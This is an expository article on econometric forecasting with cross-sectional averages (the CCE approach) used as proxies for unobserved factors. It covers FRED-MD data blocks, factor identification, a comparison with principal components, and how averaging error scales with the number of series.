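# Cross-sectional averages as proxies for unobserved factors in forecasting regressions

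## What problem do cross-sectional averages solve in a forecasting regression?

A cross-sectional average is the mean of many economic series at one date, such as the March 2026 average of the 31 labour market indicators in a widely used US database. Econometricians use such averages as proxies for factors, which are unobserved series that move many observed series at once. The business cycle is the usual example. Nobody measures it directly, but employment, output and sales all rise and fall with it. *Estimation and Inference in Large Heterogeneous Panels with a Multifactor Error Structure* (Pesaran, 2006) proposed the averages for panel regressions, which follow many countries, firms or people through time, and named the method common correlated effects (CCE). *Forecasting using cross-section average–augmented time series regressions* (Karabiyik and Westerlund, 2021) used the same kind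 of average to predict a single series such as employment or inflation.

### Too many predictors

A forecaster predicting US industrial production a year ahead can choose among well over a hundred monthly indicators. The usual method is least squares, which picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared differences between past outcomes and fitted values. This works well with a few predictors and a long history.

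With a hundred predictors it works badly or not at all. If there are more coefficients than dates, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the past perfectly, and the data provide no basis for choosing among them. This happens in practice. In the working paper behind their article, Karabiyik and Westerlund (2019) made their first forecast from 100 months of data on 132 series. Even with more dates than coefficients, each coefficient is estimated with some error, and the errors add up. In the textbook case, estimating k coefficients from T observations adds roughly k/T times the variance of the unpredictable shock to the expected squared forecast error. With 807 months of data, that is about 16 per cent of the variance for 126 coefficients and a little over 1 per cent for ten.

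So forecasters make an assumption: a few factors, r of them, drive all the candidate predictors, and whatever the predictors can reveal about the future comes through those factors. Two equations express it. The first describes the target y, the series to forecast, h periods ahead:

$$y_{t+h} = \theta' w_t + \alpha' f_t + u_{t+h}$$

Here $w_t$ contains a few known predictors, typically a constant and the current value of y, and $f_t$ contains the r factors. The coefficients are $\theta$ and $\alpha$, and $u_{t+h}$ is a shock that is unpredictable at date t. If a forecaster knew the factors and the coefficients, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error at the latest date T would be the conditional mean, $\theta' w_T + \alpha' f_T$. Econometricians call the equation a factor-augmented regression.

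The second equation describes the panel of candidate predictors:

$$x_{i,t} = \Lambda_i' f_t + e_{i,t}$$

Suppose the panel consists of m blocks, or groups of similar series, with N series in each. Then $x_{i,t}$ is a list of m numbers, one for the i-th series in each block. The matrix $\Lambda_i$ contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each series responds to each factor, and $e_{i,t}$ contains the idiosyncratic errors, the part of each series that the factors do not explain. For one series and one factor, the equation is "series equals loading times factor plus error". The errors may be somewhat correlated, as when two measures of the money supply move together for reasons unrelated to the wider economy. The correlation only has to be weak enough for the errors to average out across many series, a condition known as weak cross-sectional dependence.

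A few factors may capture only part of the variation in a large panel. In *FRED-MD*, McCracken and Ng (2015) estimated eight factors from 134 US monthly series, which together explained just under 48 per cent of the total variation. The first factor alone explained 16 per cent. The fit was much closer for some series, and the first factor explained three quarters of the variation in employment in goods-producing industries. The first equation leaves out the variation that the factors don't explain, which was more than half of the total in this panel, so the forecaster is assuming that it holds little information about the target.

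### Estimating the factors

The standard way to estimate the factors is principal components (PC). *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors* (Stock and Watson, 2002) set out the two-step forecast that most later work follows, which estimates the factors from the panel and then regresses the target on the estimates. PC chooses the factor values and the loadings together so that their products fit the observed panel as closely as possible by least squares. The resulting factor estimates are a small set of weighted averages of all the series. The weights come from the eigenvectors of the panel's covariance matrix, which records how each pair of series moves together. The first average explains as much of the panel's variance as any single average can, the second explains as much as possible of what remains, and so on.

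CCE skips this calculation. Every series gets the weight 1/N in the average of its own block and zero in the others. Averaging the second equation over the N series in each block gives

$$\bar{x}_t = \bar{\Lambda}' f_t + \bar{e}_t$$

where a bar denotes an average. Some idiosyncratic errors are positive at a given date and others negative, so they largely cancel. The factors reach all the series at the same time and do not cancel, provided that the averages together respond to every factor (the rank condition). What remains is a set of m observable series that are, nearly, combinations of the factors.

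The method needs at least as many averages as factors, because one series cannot stand in for two factors that move separately. A single average over the whole panel would be enough only if there were one factor, so the panel has to be divided into blocks that are averaged separately. In Pesaran's setting, each variable forms a block. A panel of countries contains GDP growth for every country, investment for every country and so on, and each variable yields one average across countries. Data on a single economy lack this structure, since there is only one US unemployment rate. Karabiyik and Westerlund therefore treat a category of series as if it were one variable observed many times, so that ten housing series become ten readings on housing. *Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions* (Morico and Stauskas, 2025) gives the economic argument for this, which is that series with similar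 economic features should respond to the same common shocks.

FRED-MD, the database that McCracken and Ng built with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, already sorts its series into eight such groups. It is meant to spare researchers the work of assembling and repairing their own large dataset. It began with 134 series. The largest removal listed in the St. Louis Fed's *Changes to FRED-MD* came in 2016, when the Institute for Supply Management asked for its seven survey indexes to be taken out. The April 2026 vintage contains 126 series and covers 807 months, from January 1959 to March 2026, according to *FRED-MD*, a documentation page for the forecasting package macroforecast.

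| Block | Series | Examples | Most common transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and income | 16 | industrial production, real personal income | growth rate |
| Labour market | 31 | payroll employment, unemployment rate, hourly earnings | growth rate |
| Housing | 10 | housing starts and building permits, by region | logarithm |
| Consumption, orders and inventories | 10 | retail sales, new orders for durable goods | growth rate |
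| Money and credit | 13 | M2 money stock, business loans | change in growth rate |
| Interest and exchange rates | 22 | federal funds rate, ten-year Treasury rate, yen per dollar | change |
| Prices | 20 | consumer price index, crude oil price | change in growth rate |
| Stock market | 4 | S&P 500 index, VIX volatility index | growth rate |

The blocks differ greatly in size, although the theory usually gives them all the same N to keep the notation simple. The imbalance was worse in the older US dataset that Karabiyik and Westerlund used, which had 14 categories, the largest with 27 series and the smallest with one. Averaging a single series cancels no noise. They treated the averages of the smallest categories as if they were factors observed without error, a practical fix that the large-N theory does not cover.

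### The procedure

Take a forecast of industrial production growth twelve months ahead, with FRED-MD as the panel. The steps are these.

1. **Make each series stationary.** A stationary series has a mean and a variance that do not drift over time. Most economic series fail this in raw form, so the forecaster transforms them. FRED-MD attaches a code to every series for the purpose. Industrial production becomes a monthly growth rate (the difference in logarithms), the unemployment rate becomes a monthly change, and each price index becomes a change in its inflation rate.

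2. **Put the series on a common scale.** Subtract each series' mean over time and divide by its standard deviation. Without this step a few volatile series would dominate the average of their block. The choice matters: equal weights on rescaled series amount to unequal weights on the original ones, with less weight on the volatile series. In a real forecast the means and standard deviations should come only from data up to date T.

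3. **Average within blocks.** At each date, take the plain mean of the series in each block. The 126 columns of data become eight, and these eight columns are $\bar{x}_t$.

4. **Regress the future target on today's averages.** Pair $y_{t+h}$ with $\bar{x}_t$ and $w_t$ for every date up to T − h, and run least squares. The last h months drop out because their outcomes have not happened yet. With a constant and current growth in w, the regression has ten coefficients and just under 800 observations to estimate them from.

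5. **Insert the latest values.** The forecast is $\hat{y}_{T+h|T} = \hat{\theta}' w_T + \hat{\alpha}' \bar{x}_T$, where hats mark the least-squares estimates.

The vector $\hat{\alpha}$ has m entries, one for each average, while $\alpha$ in the first equation has r entries, one for each factor. The two are not directly comparable, even when m equals r, because an average is a mixture of factors and need not match any single one.

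### What it means for N and T to grow

Nearly every result about this method is stated "as N and T go to infinity". The phrase describes a thought experiment in which the number of blocks stays fixed while the number of price series in each block (N) and the length of the history (T) grow without limit. An error that shrinks to zero in this experiment should be small in a large dataset, and the rate at which it shrinks indicates how large the dataset has to be.

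Suppose the idiosyncratic errors are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. Their average, $\bar{e}_t$, then has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.5 for the four stock market series in FRED-MD and about 0.18 for the 31 labour market series. Halving it takes four times as many series. Econometricians write $\bar{e}_t = O_p(N^{-1/2})$ and say that the error is of order $1/\sqrt{N}$. This means that, for any probability below one, there is a fixed bound that $\sqrt{N}$ times the error stays within with at least that probability, however large N becomes. The related symbol $o_p(1)$ stands for any term that shrinks to zero in probability. Both symbols describe how a term behaves as N grows, not how large it is at a given N. An error with standard deviation $10/\sqrt{N}$ therefore has the same order as one with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{N}$.

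When N and T both grow, some results also need a condition on their relative speed. The condition $\sqrt{T}/N \to 0$ requires N to grow faster than the square root of T, and the stricter $T/N \to 0$ requires N to grow faster than T. A single dataset can't satisfy or violate a limit, but its dimensions give a rough sense of whether the condition is a reasonable approximation. In FRED-MD, the square root of T is about 28 and the average block has about 16 series, so even the milder condition doesn't obviously describe the data. The stricter condition suits data with far more series per block than months, but FRED-MD has far more months than series per block.

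### From nuisance to source of the forecast

Pesaran was not trying to forecast anything. Labour economists who estimate the effect of schooling on wages face the kind of problem he had in mind, and Ditzen and Karavias (2025), in *Interactive, Grouped and Non-separable Fixed Effects*, use it as an example. Workers differ in skills that no dataset records, and the price the market pays for those skills changes over the years. The price is a factor and a worker's skill is a loading. If skilled workers also stay in school longer, a regression that omits the skill term credits schooling with some of the effect of skill. In symbols, with $z_{i,t}$ for the observed regressors of unit i:

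$$y_{i,t} = \beta' z_{i,t} + \gamma_i' f_t + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

The researcher wants $\beta$. The factor term is a nuisance.

Coakley, Fuertes and Smith had earlier proposed running the regression without the factors, extracting principal components from its residuals and adding those to a second regression. In the working-paper version of his article, Pesaran (2002) showed that omitting the factors biases the slope in the first regression, and that this bias carries over into the residuals. In the simple case he worked through, the final estimate was correct only if the factor and the average regressor were either uncorrelated or perfectly correlated. Cross-sectional averages avoid this problem because they require no first-stage estimate of $\beta$. The researcher averages y and z across all units at each date, adds these averages to the regression and runs least squares. The coefficients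 on the averages have no interpretation, but the method doesn't require one.

Karabiyik and Westerlund instead used the averages as predictors. In their abstract, they call it "quite surprising" that no one had yet considered averages for forecasting. That is fair for the single-equation regression above, but by 2009 researchers were already forecasting with global vector autoregressions, which link many countries' models through averages of foreign variables.

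Forecasting with cross-sectional averages is harder than using them in a panel regression, partly because there is less data. In a panel regression, every unit has its own outcome series, and all of them can help estimate $\beta$. A forecasting regression has one outcome series with T observations. Karabiyik and Westerlund describe the task as doing "more with less". A panel researcher only needs the averages to control for the factors, but a forecaster also needs good estimates of the coefficients on the averages, because multiplying them by the latest averages gives the part of the forecast that the method is meant to supply.

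The averaging error also matters more in a forecast than in a panel estimate. A panel estimate of $\beta$ uses sums over all T dates, so errors from different dates offset each other. When the rank condition holds, Pesaran finds that what remains of the factors after adding the averages is only of order $1/N$ plus $1/\sqrt{NT}$. A forecast uses the averages at the latest date, so that date's idiosyncratic error enters it directly. Karabiyik and Westerlund split the gap between the forecast and the conditional mean into a part of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, from estimating the coefficients, and a part of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, from averaging finitely many series. With 16 units or series and 807 months, and leaving constants aside, the panel terms are about 0.06 and 0.01, while $1/\sqrt{N}$ is 0.25. The $1/\sqrt{N}$ term shrinks only if the blocks contain more series, however long the history.

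## Why are the factors identified only up to a linear transformation, and why is that enough to forecast?

In econometrics, a quantity is identified if unlimited data would determine its value. In a panel with a single factor, doubling the factor at every date and halving every loading leaves each product of loading and factor unchanged, so every observed series stays the same. The same is true of reversing the sign of both. The product is therefore identified, but the factor and the loadings are not.

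With several factors there is more freedom, because the factors can also be mixed. Let A be any invertible r × r matrix, and define new factors $f_t^* = A f_t$ and new loadings $\Lambda_i^* = (A')^{-1}\Lambda_i$. Then

$$\Lambda_i^{*\prime} f_t^* = \Lambda_i' A^{-1} A f_t = \Lambda_i' f_t$$

Suppose one economist describes an economy by a demand factor $f_1$ and a supply factor $f_2$, and another uses their sum $g_1$ and their difference $g_2$. If the first economist writes a series as $f_1 + 0.5f_2$, the second writes the same series as $0.75g_1 + 0.25g_2$. Their models fit every series equally well at every date, so we cannot tell from the data which description is right.

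Barigozzi (2022) explains in *Asymptotic Theory of Principal Component Analysis for High-Dimensional Time Series Data* that it takes r² restrictions to rule out every alternative, because the matrix A has r² entries. The usual restrictions for principal components require the estimated factors to be uncorrelated with a variance of one, and the products of the loadings on any two different factors to sum to zero across the series. With two factors, that makes three restrictions on the factors and one on the loadings. The signs of the factors are still undetermined. Chudik and Pesaran (2013), in *Large Panel Data Models with Cross-Sectional Dependence*, require only that the true factors be uncorrelated with a variance of one, which still allows a pair of factors to be rotated through any angle.

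These restrictions are mostly conventions. There is no general economic reason why the products of the loadings on demand and supply should sum to zero. A forecaster does not need the restrictions, because the conditional mean is the same under every choice of $A$. If the factors become $Af_t$, their coefficients become $(A')^{-1}\alpha$, and the two changes cancel in the product $\alpha' f_t$.

### How the regression absorbs the unknown matrix

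The averages are one particular mixture of the factors plus noise, $\bar{x}_t = \bar{\Lambda}' f_t + \bar{e}_t$. Suppose first that there are as many averages as factors (m = r) and that the average loading matrix $\bar{\Lambda}$ is invertible. Solving for the factors gives

$$f_t = (\bar{\Lambda}')^{-1}(\bar{x}_t - \bar{e}_t)$$

We cannot compute the right-hand side because $\bar{\Lambda}$ is an average of unobserved loadings. Pesaran faced the same problem in the panel setting. He called the averages "observable proxies" for the factors and noted that estimating the factors themselves would still require the unknown parameters.

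The forecaster's way out is to substitute the solution into the forecasting regression:

$$y_{t+h} = \theta' w_t + (\bar{\Lambda}^{-1}\alpha)'\bar{x}_t + u_{t+h} - (\bar{\Lambda}^{-1}\alpha)'\bar{e}_t$$

The coefficients on the averages are now $\bar{\Lambda}^{-1}\alpha$, a vector of r numbers that least squares estimates directly, without needing to separate $\alpha$ from $\bar{\Lambda}$. The coefficients $\theta$ on the known predictors keep their original meaning.

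With estimated coefficients $\hat{\alpha}$, the factor part of the forecast misses its target by

$$\hat{\alpha}'\bar{x}_T - \alpha' f_T = (\bar{\Lambda}\hat{\alpha} - \alpha)' f_T + \hat{\alpha}'\bar{e}_T$$

Karabiyik and Westerlund prove that $\bar{\Lambda}\hat{\alpha}$ converges to $\alpha$ as N and T grow, so the first term vanishes. The second term, the averaging error, also vanishes. The product of the coefficients and factors is therefore estimated consistently, even though neither the coefficients nor the factors are estimated consistently on their own.

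The argument holds only if $\bar{\Lambda}$ is the same at the forecast date as in the estimation sample. When a database loses series, as FRED-MD did in 2016, an average that includes those series before the change and omits them afterwards has a different loading matrix in each period, and no single set of coefficients is correct for both. The forecaster then has to recompute the whole history of the average from the remaining series.

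### An example with two factors and two blocks

Let the first block contain output series and the second price series, and ignore the noise. The averages are

$$\bar{x}_1 = f_1 + 0.5f_2, \qquad \bar{x}_2 = 0.2f_1 + f_2$$

and the factors enter the target as $f_1 - 0.5f_2$. Solving the two equations for the factors gives

$$f_1 = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - 0.5\bar{x}_2}{0.9}, \qquad f_2 = \frac{\bar{x}_2 - 0.2\bar{x}_1}{0.9}$$

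Inserting these into the target yields

$$f_1 - 0.5f_2 = \frac{1.1\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{0.9} \approx 1.222\bar{x}_1 - 1.111\bar{x}_2$$

If the factors are 2 and 1 at the latest date, someone who knew them would forecast 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The forecaster sees only the averages, 2.5 and 1.4, and computes 1.222 × 2.5 − 1.111 × 1.4, which is also 1.5.

The forecaster loses any knowledge of the individual factors, because the coefficients on the averages can differ from those on the factors in both size and sign. Here, the coefficient on the price average is more than twice as large as the coefficient on the second factor. If the target were $f_1 + 0.3f_2$, the coefficients on the averages would be about 1.044 and −0.222, so the price average would get a negative coefficient even though it responds positively to both factors and both factors raise the target.

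The coefficients also don't show which factor matters. Suppose the target depends on $f_1$ alone. The coefficients are then 1.111 on the output average and −0.556 on the price average. The price average is still indispensable because the regression uses it to subtract $f_2$ from the output average. A forecaster can still test whether the factors help as a group, because $\bar{\Lambda}$ is invertible and so the coefficients on the averages are all zero exactly when the coefficients on the factors are all zero.

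The forecasts are equal only if the regression uses least squares and includes all the averages. As Morico and Stauskas point out, projecting on the averages is the same as projecting on any full-rank transformation of them, so the fitted values agree exactly in any sample. This equality generally fails when a method penalizes large coefficients or drops some of the regressors. In the case just described, a forecaster who knew the factors could drop the second one without harming the forecast, but dropping the price average would make the forecast worse.

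### More averages than factors

FRED-MD has eight blocks, and there may well be fewer than eight factors. When m exceeds r, $\bar{\Lambda}'$ has more rows than columns and no ordinary inverse. If the rank condition holds, it still has a Moore–Penrose inverse, a generalization of the inverse to matrices that are not square:

$$(\bar{\Lambda}')^{+} = (\bar{\Lambda}\bar{\Lambda}')^{-1}\bar{\Lambda}$$

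Multiplying $\bar{\Lambda}'$ on the left by its pseudo-inverse $(\bar{\Lambda}')^{+}$ gives the r × r identity matrix, so the factors can be written in terms of the averages as $f_t = (\bar{\Lambda}')^{+}(\bar{x}_t - \bar{e}_t)$. This is the least-squares formula, which gives the values of the r factors that fit all m equations as closely as possible. Pesaran's original argument uses this step. When m equals r, the pseudo-inverse is the ordinary inverse.

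Suppose there are one factor and two averages, $\bar{x}_1 = f$ and $\bar{x}_2 = 0.5f$, again without noise. The Moore–Penrose inverse is (0.8, 0.4), and $0.8\bar{x}_1 + 0.4\bar{x}_2$ equals f, but so do $\bar{x}_1$ and $2\bar{x}_2$. If the target is f, any pair of coefficients in which the first plus half the second equals one gives a perfect forecast. The forecast is therefore still determined, although the coefficients on the averages no longer are. In real data, noise makes one pair fit best, which affects the redundant averages and the forecast intervals.

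### How principal components transform the factors

Principal components also recover the factors only up to a matrix, but a different one. The matrix for averages, $\bar{\Lambda}'$, contains only mean loadings, so for a given set of series it does not depend on the factors' values or the sample length. Barigozzi breaks the matrix for principal components down into a scale, a rotation and a sign for each factor. The scale comes from the covariance of the factors, and the rotation depends on that covariance and on the loadings of every series in the panel. The signs are arbitrary and can change from one sample to the next.

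Bai and Ng (2020), in *Simpler Proofs For Approximate Factor Models of Large Dimensions*, give several valid formulas for the transformation matrix, which agree only as N and T grow. One comes from regressing the true factors on the estimated ones. Every formula contains estimated factors or loadings, so its value depends on the sample. Their result for the common component, the product of loadings and factors, does not involve the matrix.

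The example shows the difference in numbers. Suppose that the two factors are uncorrelated with a variance of one, that the blocks are equally large, and that all the series in a block have the same loadings. Principal components then give the following indexes, apart from their signs:

$$p_1 \approx 0.653f_1 + 0.758f_2, \qquad p_2 \approx 0.758f_1 - 0.653f_2$$

| Predictors | Values when the factors are 2 and 1 | Coefficients | Forecast |
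|---|---|---|---|
| True factors | 2 and 1 | 1 and −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Block averages | 2.5 and 1.4 | 1.222 and −1.111 | 1.5 |
| Principal components | 2.063 and 0.863 | 0.274 and 1.084 | 1.5 |

The two components are uncorrelated by construction, whereas the two averages have a correlation of about 0.61. The matrix for the averages is therefore not a rotation in the geometric sense, although researchers often call both matrices rotations. The correlation does not worsen the forecast here, but with noisy data and a short history, a high correlation would make the separate coefficients on the averages imprecise.

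The dependence on the sample also affects routine forecasting. When a new month of data arrives, a forecaster who uses principal components has to re-estimate the indexes for all dates, and a sign may flip. The old coefficients then no longer fit the new indexes, so the forecaster has to rerun the regression too. Stauskas and Westerlund (2022), in *Tests of Equal Forecasting Accuracy for Nested Models with Estimated CCE Factors*, note as an advantage of averages that they need no such re-estimation. This is strictly true only if the series are averaged as they are. If the forecaster first standardizes them with means and standard deviations up to the latest date, each new month also changes the past averages slightly.

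### Are averages easier to interpret?

Karabiyik and Westerlund list "easy interpretation" among the advantages of averages, and Stauskas and Westerlund repeat the claim. Their case against principal components is fairly strong. Every series in the panel influences every component, and because the components must be uncorrelated, none is likely to match an economic concept exactly. Researchers usually label a component after the series it explains best. Karabiyik and Westerlund describe the seven components of a US panel that Stock and Watson examined in 2005. The first mainly reflected output and employment, but the second combined interest rates, consumption, stock prices and inflation. Inflation appeared again in the third, interest rates in the fourth and employment in the fifth.

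Despois and Doz (2019), in *Identifying and interpreting the factors in factor models via sparsity*, also call estimated factors "notoriously difficult to interpret" unless the researcher imposes a meaning through restrictions. They keep principal components but try to make the factors easier to interpret, either by rotating them or by using sparse versions of the method, which set many of the numbers linking series and factors to zero.

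A block average does have an obvious meaning as a quantity. The price average is the mean of 20 price series, and a central banker can follow its movements without knowing matrix algebra. A principal component is also a weighted average with known weights, but it has a separate weight for each of 126 series, which makes it much harder to say what it measures.

The price average may combine several factors rather than measure a distinct price factor. In the example it responds to both factors, and a real price average would presumably rise both when demand is strong and when oil is scarce. It would track a single factor only if the average loadings of the price series on all the other factors were zero. We cannot check this from the averages alone, because $\bar{\Lambda}$ is unobserved.

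The coefficients also need careful interpretation. In the example, −1.111 is the change in the forecast when the price average is one unit higher and the output average is the same. This reading is valid for prediction, but the coefficient combines the effects of two factors moving in opposite directions. For the price average to rise by one while the output average stays the same, $f_1$ has to fall by 0.556 and $f_2$ has to rise by 1.111.

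This matters for interpreting Karabiyik and Westerlund's own forecasts. They searched over all combinations of 14 category averages and kept between one and five for each target, most often those for output and income, employment and hours, and prices. The selected averages were useful for prediction together, but the selection of the price average doesn't establish that a price factor drives the target, since an average can improve the forecast by removing an irrelevant factor from another average.

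When m equals r, a researcher can also identify the factors by defining them as $\bar{\Lambda}' f_t$. The price factor is then whatever moves the average price series, and the average loading matrix becomes the identity, which supplies exactly the r² restrictions needed. Barigozzi describes a similar convention, in which the first r series of the panel serve as noisy measures of the r factors. He finds it appealing but points out that it depends on the order of the series. With averages, the definition depends on how the series are grouped. Factors defined this way will usually be correlated, and there is no reason to expect them to match separate economic causes such as demand and supply.

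To learn about the causes, a researcher has to bring in assumptions from outside the panel. Bai and Ng (2013), in *Principal components estimation and identification of static factors*, study conditions under which principal components estimate the factors without any rotation, and Bai and Wang (2012), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Factor Models*, propose restrictions with an economic interpretation. Such restrictions can be demanding. Barigozzi shows that confidence intervals for the loadings require more than assuming that the true factors are uncorrelated with a variance of one and that the loadings satisfy the matching condition in the limit. Under those assumptions, the unknown matrix converges to one that only changes signs, but it does so at the rate $1/\sqrt{T}$, as slowly as the estimation error in the loadings shrinks. He therefore requires the factors to be exactly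 uncorrelated, with a variance of exactly one, in the sample, and treats their realized values as given.

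## How large is the error from averaging a finite number of series?

Take one block at one date. Suppose that each of its N series has an idiosyncratic error with mean zero and variance $\sigma_e^2$, and that the errors are uncorrelated. The variance of a sum of uncorrelated terms is the sum of their variances, so the N errors add up to a total with variance $N\sigma_e^2$. Dividing that total by N divides its variance by N²:

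$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e_t) = \frac{N\sigma_e^2}{N^2} = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{N}$$

The standard deviation, $\sigma_e/\sqrt{N}$, is the typical size of the averaging error, and this is where the square-root rate comes from.

The calculation does not involve T, so the error at a given date is no larger in a short history than in a long one. In *Learning Latent Factors from Diversified Projections and its Applications*, Fan and Liao (2019) study weighted averages with weights fixed in advance and show that $\sqrt{N}$ times the error is approximately normal at each date once N is large, even if the panel covers only a few dates. They count this as an advantage because forecasters often prefer short samples, fearing that older data describe a different economy.

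### Correlated errors

The errors within a block are probably correlated. The price block of FRED-MD contains overlapping versions of the consumer price index, such as one without food and one without medical care, and a mistake in measuring rents would affect both.

Suppose that every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the total then consists of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to $\rho\sigma_e^2$. Dividing by N² gives

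$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e_t) = \sigma_e^2\left[\frac{1}{N} + \rho\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\right]$$

The first term vanishes as N grows, but the second approaches $\rho\sigma_e^2$. With 100 series and a correlation of only 0.05, the variance is about 0.06 times $\sigma_e^2$, compared with 0.01 under independence. The average is then about as noisy as an average of 17 independent series, and adding more series cannot make it less noisy than an average of 20 independent series.

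A hidden factor produces this pattern. If each error is $\sqrt{\rho}\,g_t$ plus an independent part, the independent parts cancel in the average and $g_t$ remains. *Inference in matrix-valued time series with common stochastic trends* (2025) contains a case in which a common factor in the error term keeps the averaged error from shrinking to zero. *Forecasting with panel data* (2024) likewise concludes that if the dependence within a group, such as an industry or state, is not weak enough, the model has left out a strong common factor. The forecaster then has to count $g_t$ among the r factors, which may require more averages.

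Correlation between the errors does much less harm if each error is correlated with only a few others. Suppose the series come in clusters of five, with an error correlation of 0.5 within a cluster and none between clusters. Each error is then correlated with four others, and the variance of the average is $\sigma_e^2(1 + 4 \times 0.5)/N$, or $3\sigma_e^2/N$. This is three times as large as under independence, but it still falls to zero at the rate 1/N.

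Chudik and Pesaran use this difference to define weak and strong dependence. Dependence is weak if, as N grows, the variance goes to zero for every weighted average in which no small group of series dominates the weights. It is strong if the variance of at least one such average stays above some positive number. They also relate the definition to the largest eigenvalue of the errors' covariance matrix, which is the largest variance that a weighted sum of the errors can have when the squared weights add up to one. Dependence is strong exactly when this eigenvalue grows in proportion to N. If the errors have unit variance, the eigenvalue is 3 in the clustered example, whatever the number of series. With a common correlation of 0.05, it is about 6 for 100 series and about 51 for 1,000.

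The definition covers every weighted average, so it is stricter than necessary for a forecaster who uses only plain averages. If half the series respond positively to a hidden shock and the other half respond negatively by the same amount, the shock cancels out in the plain average, even though the series are strongly dependent.

Under weak dependence, the averaging error vanishes as the number of series, N, grows, but not necessarily at the square-root rate. Chudik and Pesaran describe intermediate cases with an exponent of dependence, δ. In a factor setting, the variance of the average has two parts, which fall like $N^{2(\delta-1)}$ and 1/N. Dependence is strong at δ = 1 and weak at δ = 0.75, but in the latter case the standard deviation falls only like $N^{-1/4}$, so halving the error takes sixteen times as many series, compared with four times as many at the square-root rate.

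The forecasting theory therefore needs a stronger assumption. Karabiyik and Westerlund assume that $\sqrt{N}\,\bar e_t$ has a normal distribution with finite variance in the limit, which rules out the slower rates. This is still weaker than the assumption in Pesaran's original proofs that errors are independent across units.

Weak and strong correlation differ in what happens as N grows, so a single panel may not be enough to tell them apart. With 100 series, the clustered errors give a variance of $0.030\sigma_e^2$, and a common correlation of 0.02 gives almost the same. With 1,000 series, the variances are $0.003\sigma_e^2$ and $0.021\sigma_e^2$. A forecaster with 16 price series cannot add another thousand, so the total amount of correlation in the block matters more than whether it is classified as weak or strong.

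Ignoring the correlation when calculating the error is also risky. The formula $\sigma_e^2/N$ is too small when the correlation is positive and too large when it is negative. Similarly, with principal components, ignoring the correlation can either overstate or understate the uncertainty about the factors, according to *The empirical distribution of sequential LS factors in Multi-level Dynamic Factor Models* (2026). Bai and Ng (2006) argued for ignoring the correlation when it is slight, because estimating many small correlations adds sampling error.

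### Unequal weights

If series i has weight $\omega_i$, and the errors are uncorrelated with the same variance, the variance of the weighted average is

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i \omega_i e_{i,t}\Big) = \sigma_e^2\sum_{i=1}^{N}\omega_i^2$$

Among weights that add up to one, equal weights give the smallest sum of squared weights, 1/N. The reciprocal of this sum can be read as an effective number of series. If one series out of 100 gets half the weight and the others share the rest equally, the squared weights add up to about 0.25, so the average is about as noisy as an equally weighted average of four series. Adding more series to the other half hardly helps, because the error of the dominant series does not average out.

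Pesaran requires each weight to be of order 1/N and the sum of the absolute weights to stay bounded. Together, these conditions make the sum of squared weights of order 1/N. They exclude averages in which one series keeps a fixed share of the weight as N grows, and averages that use only the first five series however many become available. They also exclude large positive and negative weights that offset each other, since these would magnify the errors. Equal weights satisfy both conditions.

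The conditions don't determine which weights are best. Pesaran finds that the choice does not affect the limiting distribution of his estimators of individual slopes, and he recommends equal weights when N is reasonably large. For smaller panels he mentions output shares or trade weights, which can be very uneven. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, and a weight of a quarter on one country limits the effective number of countries to at most 16, however many the panel contains.

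If some series are noisier than others, weighting each in inverse proportion to its error variance, rather than equally, minimizes the noise in the average. Pesaran derives the same weights for his pooled estimator, which assumes that all units share one slope. If half the series have an error variance of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, inverse-variance weights reduce the variance of the averaged error by a quarter compared with equal weights. However, the forecaster has to estimate the variances first, and a series with little noise may also respond little to the factor.

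The size of the error depends on the noise relative to the signal, which Fan and Liao express through the "effective dimension". With one factor and one average of $N$ series, it is $N\bar\lambda^2$, where $\bar\lambda$ is the average loading. In their bound on the distance between the forecast and the conditional mean, the averaging error is of order $1/(|\bar\lambda|\sqrt{N})$, so a low average loading makes it larger. Adding series with low loadings can therefore make the average a worse proxy. Thirty series with an average loading of 0.6 have an effective dimension of 10.8. Adding seventy series with an average loading of 0.17 lowers the overall average loading to 0.3 and the effective dimension to about 9.

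The result holds even if the loadings shrink towards zero as the panel grows, as long as the effective dimension keeps growing. Loadings may shrink, for instance, because a database adds the most relevant series first.

### What the noise does to a forecast

Consider a target that depends on a single factor, with no other predictors:

$$y_{t+h} = \alpha f_t + u_{t+h}, \qquad \bar x_t = \bar\lambda f_t + \bar e_t$$

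Let $\sigma_f^2$ be the variance of the factor, and suppose that the errors are uncorrelated. Someone who ignored the noise would divide the average by $\bar\lambda$ to recover the factor and then multiply by α, so the coefficient on the average would be $\alpha/\bar\lambda$. The coefficient with the smallest mean squared error is the covariance of the target and the average divided by the variance of the average:

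$$b = \frac{\alpha\bar\lambda\sigma_f^2}{\bar\lambda^2\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_e^2/N} = \frac{\alpha}{\bar\lambda}\,\kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{N\bar\lambda^2\sigma_f^2}{N\bar\lambda^2\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

The number κ lies between zero and one. It is the share of the variance of the average that comes from the factor. The noise therefore shrinks the coefficient towards zero, which econometricians call attenuation. Even with this best coefficient, the forecast is worse than one based on the true factor. The extra mean squared error is the part of the factor's contribution that the average fails to capture:

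$$\alpha^2\sigma_f^2(1-\kappa) = \frac{\alpha^2\sigma_f^2\sigma_e^2}{N\bar\lambda^2\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

The table uses unit variances, an effect α of 1 and an average loading of 0.5. Leaving out the factor altogether would add 1 to the mean squared error.

| N | Best coefficient, uncorrelated errors | Extra error with that coefficient | Extra error with a coefficient of 2 | Extra error when all pairs of errors have correlation 0.05 |
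|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 30 | 1.76 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 200 | 1.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

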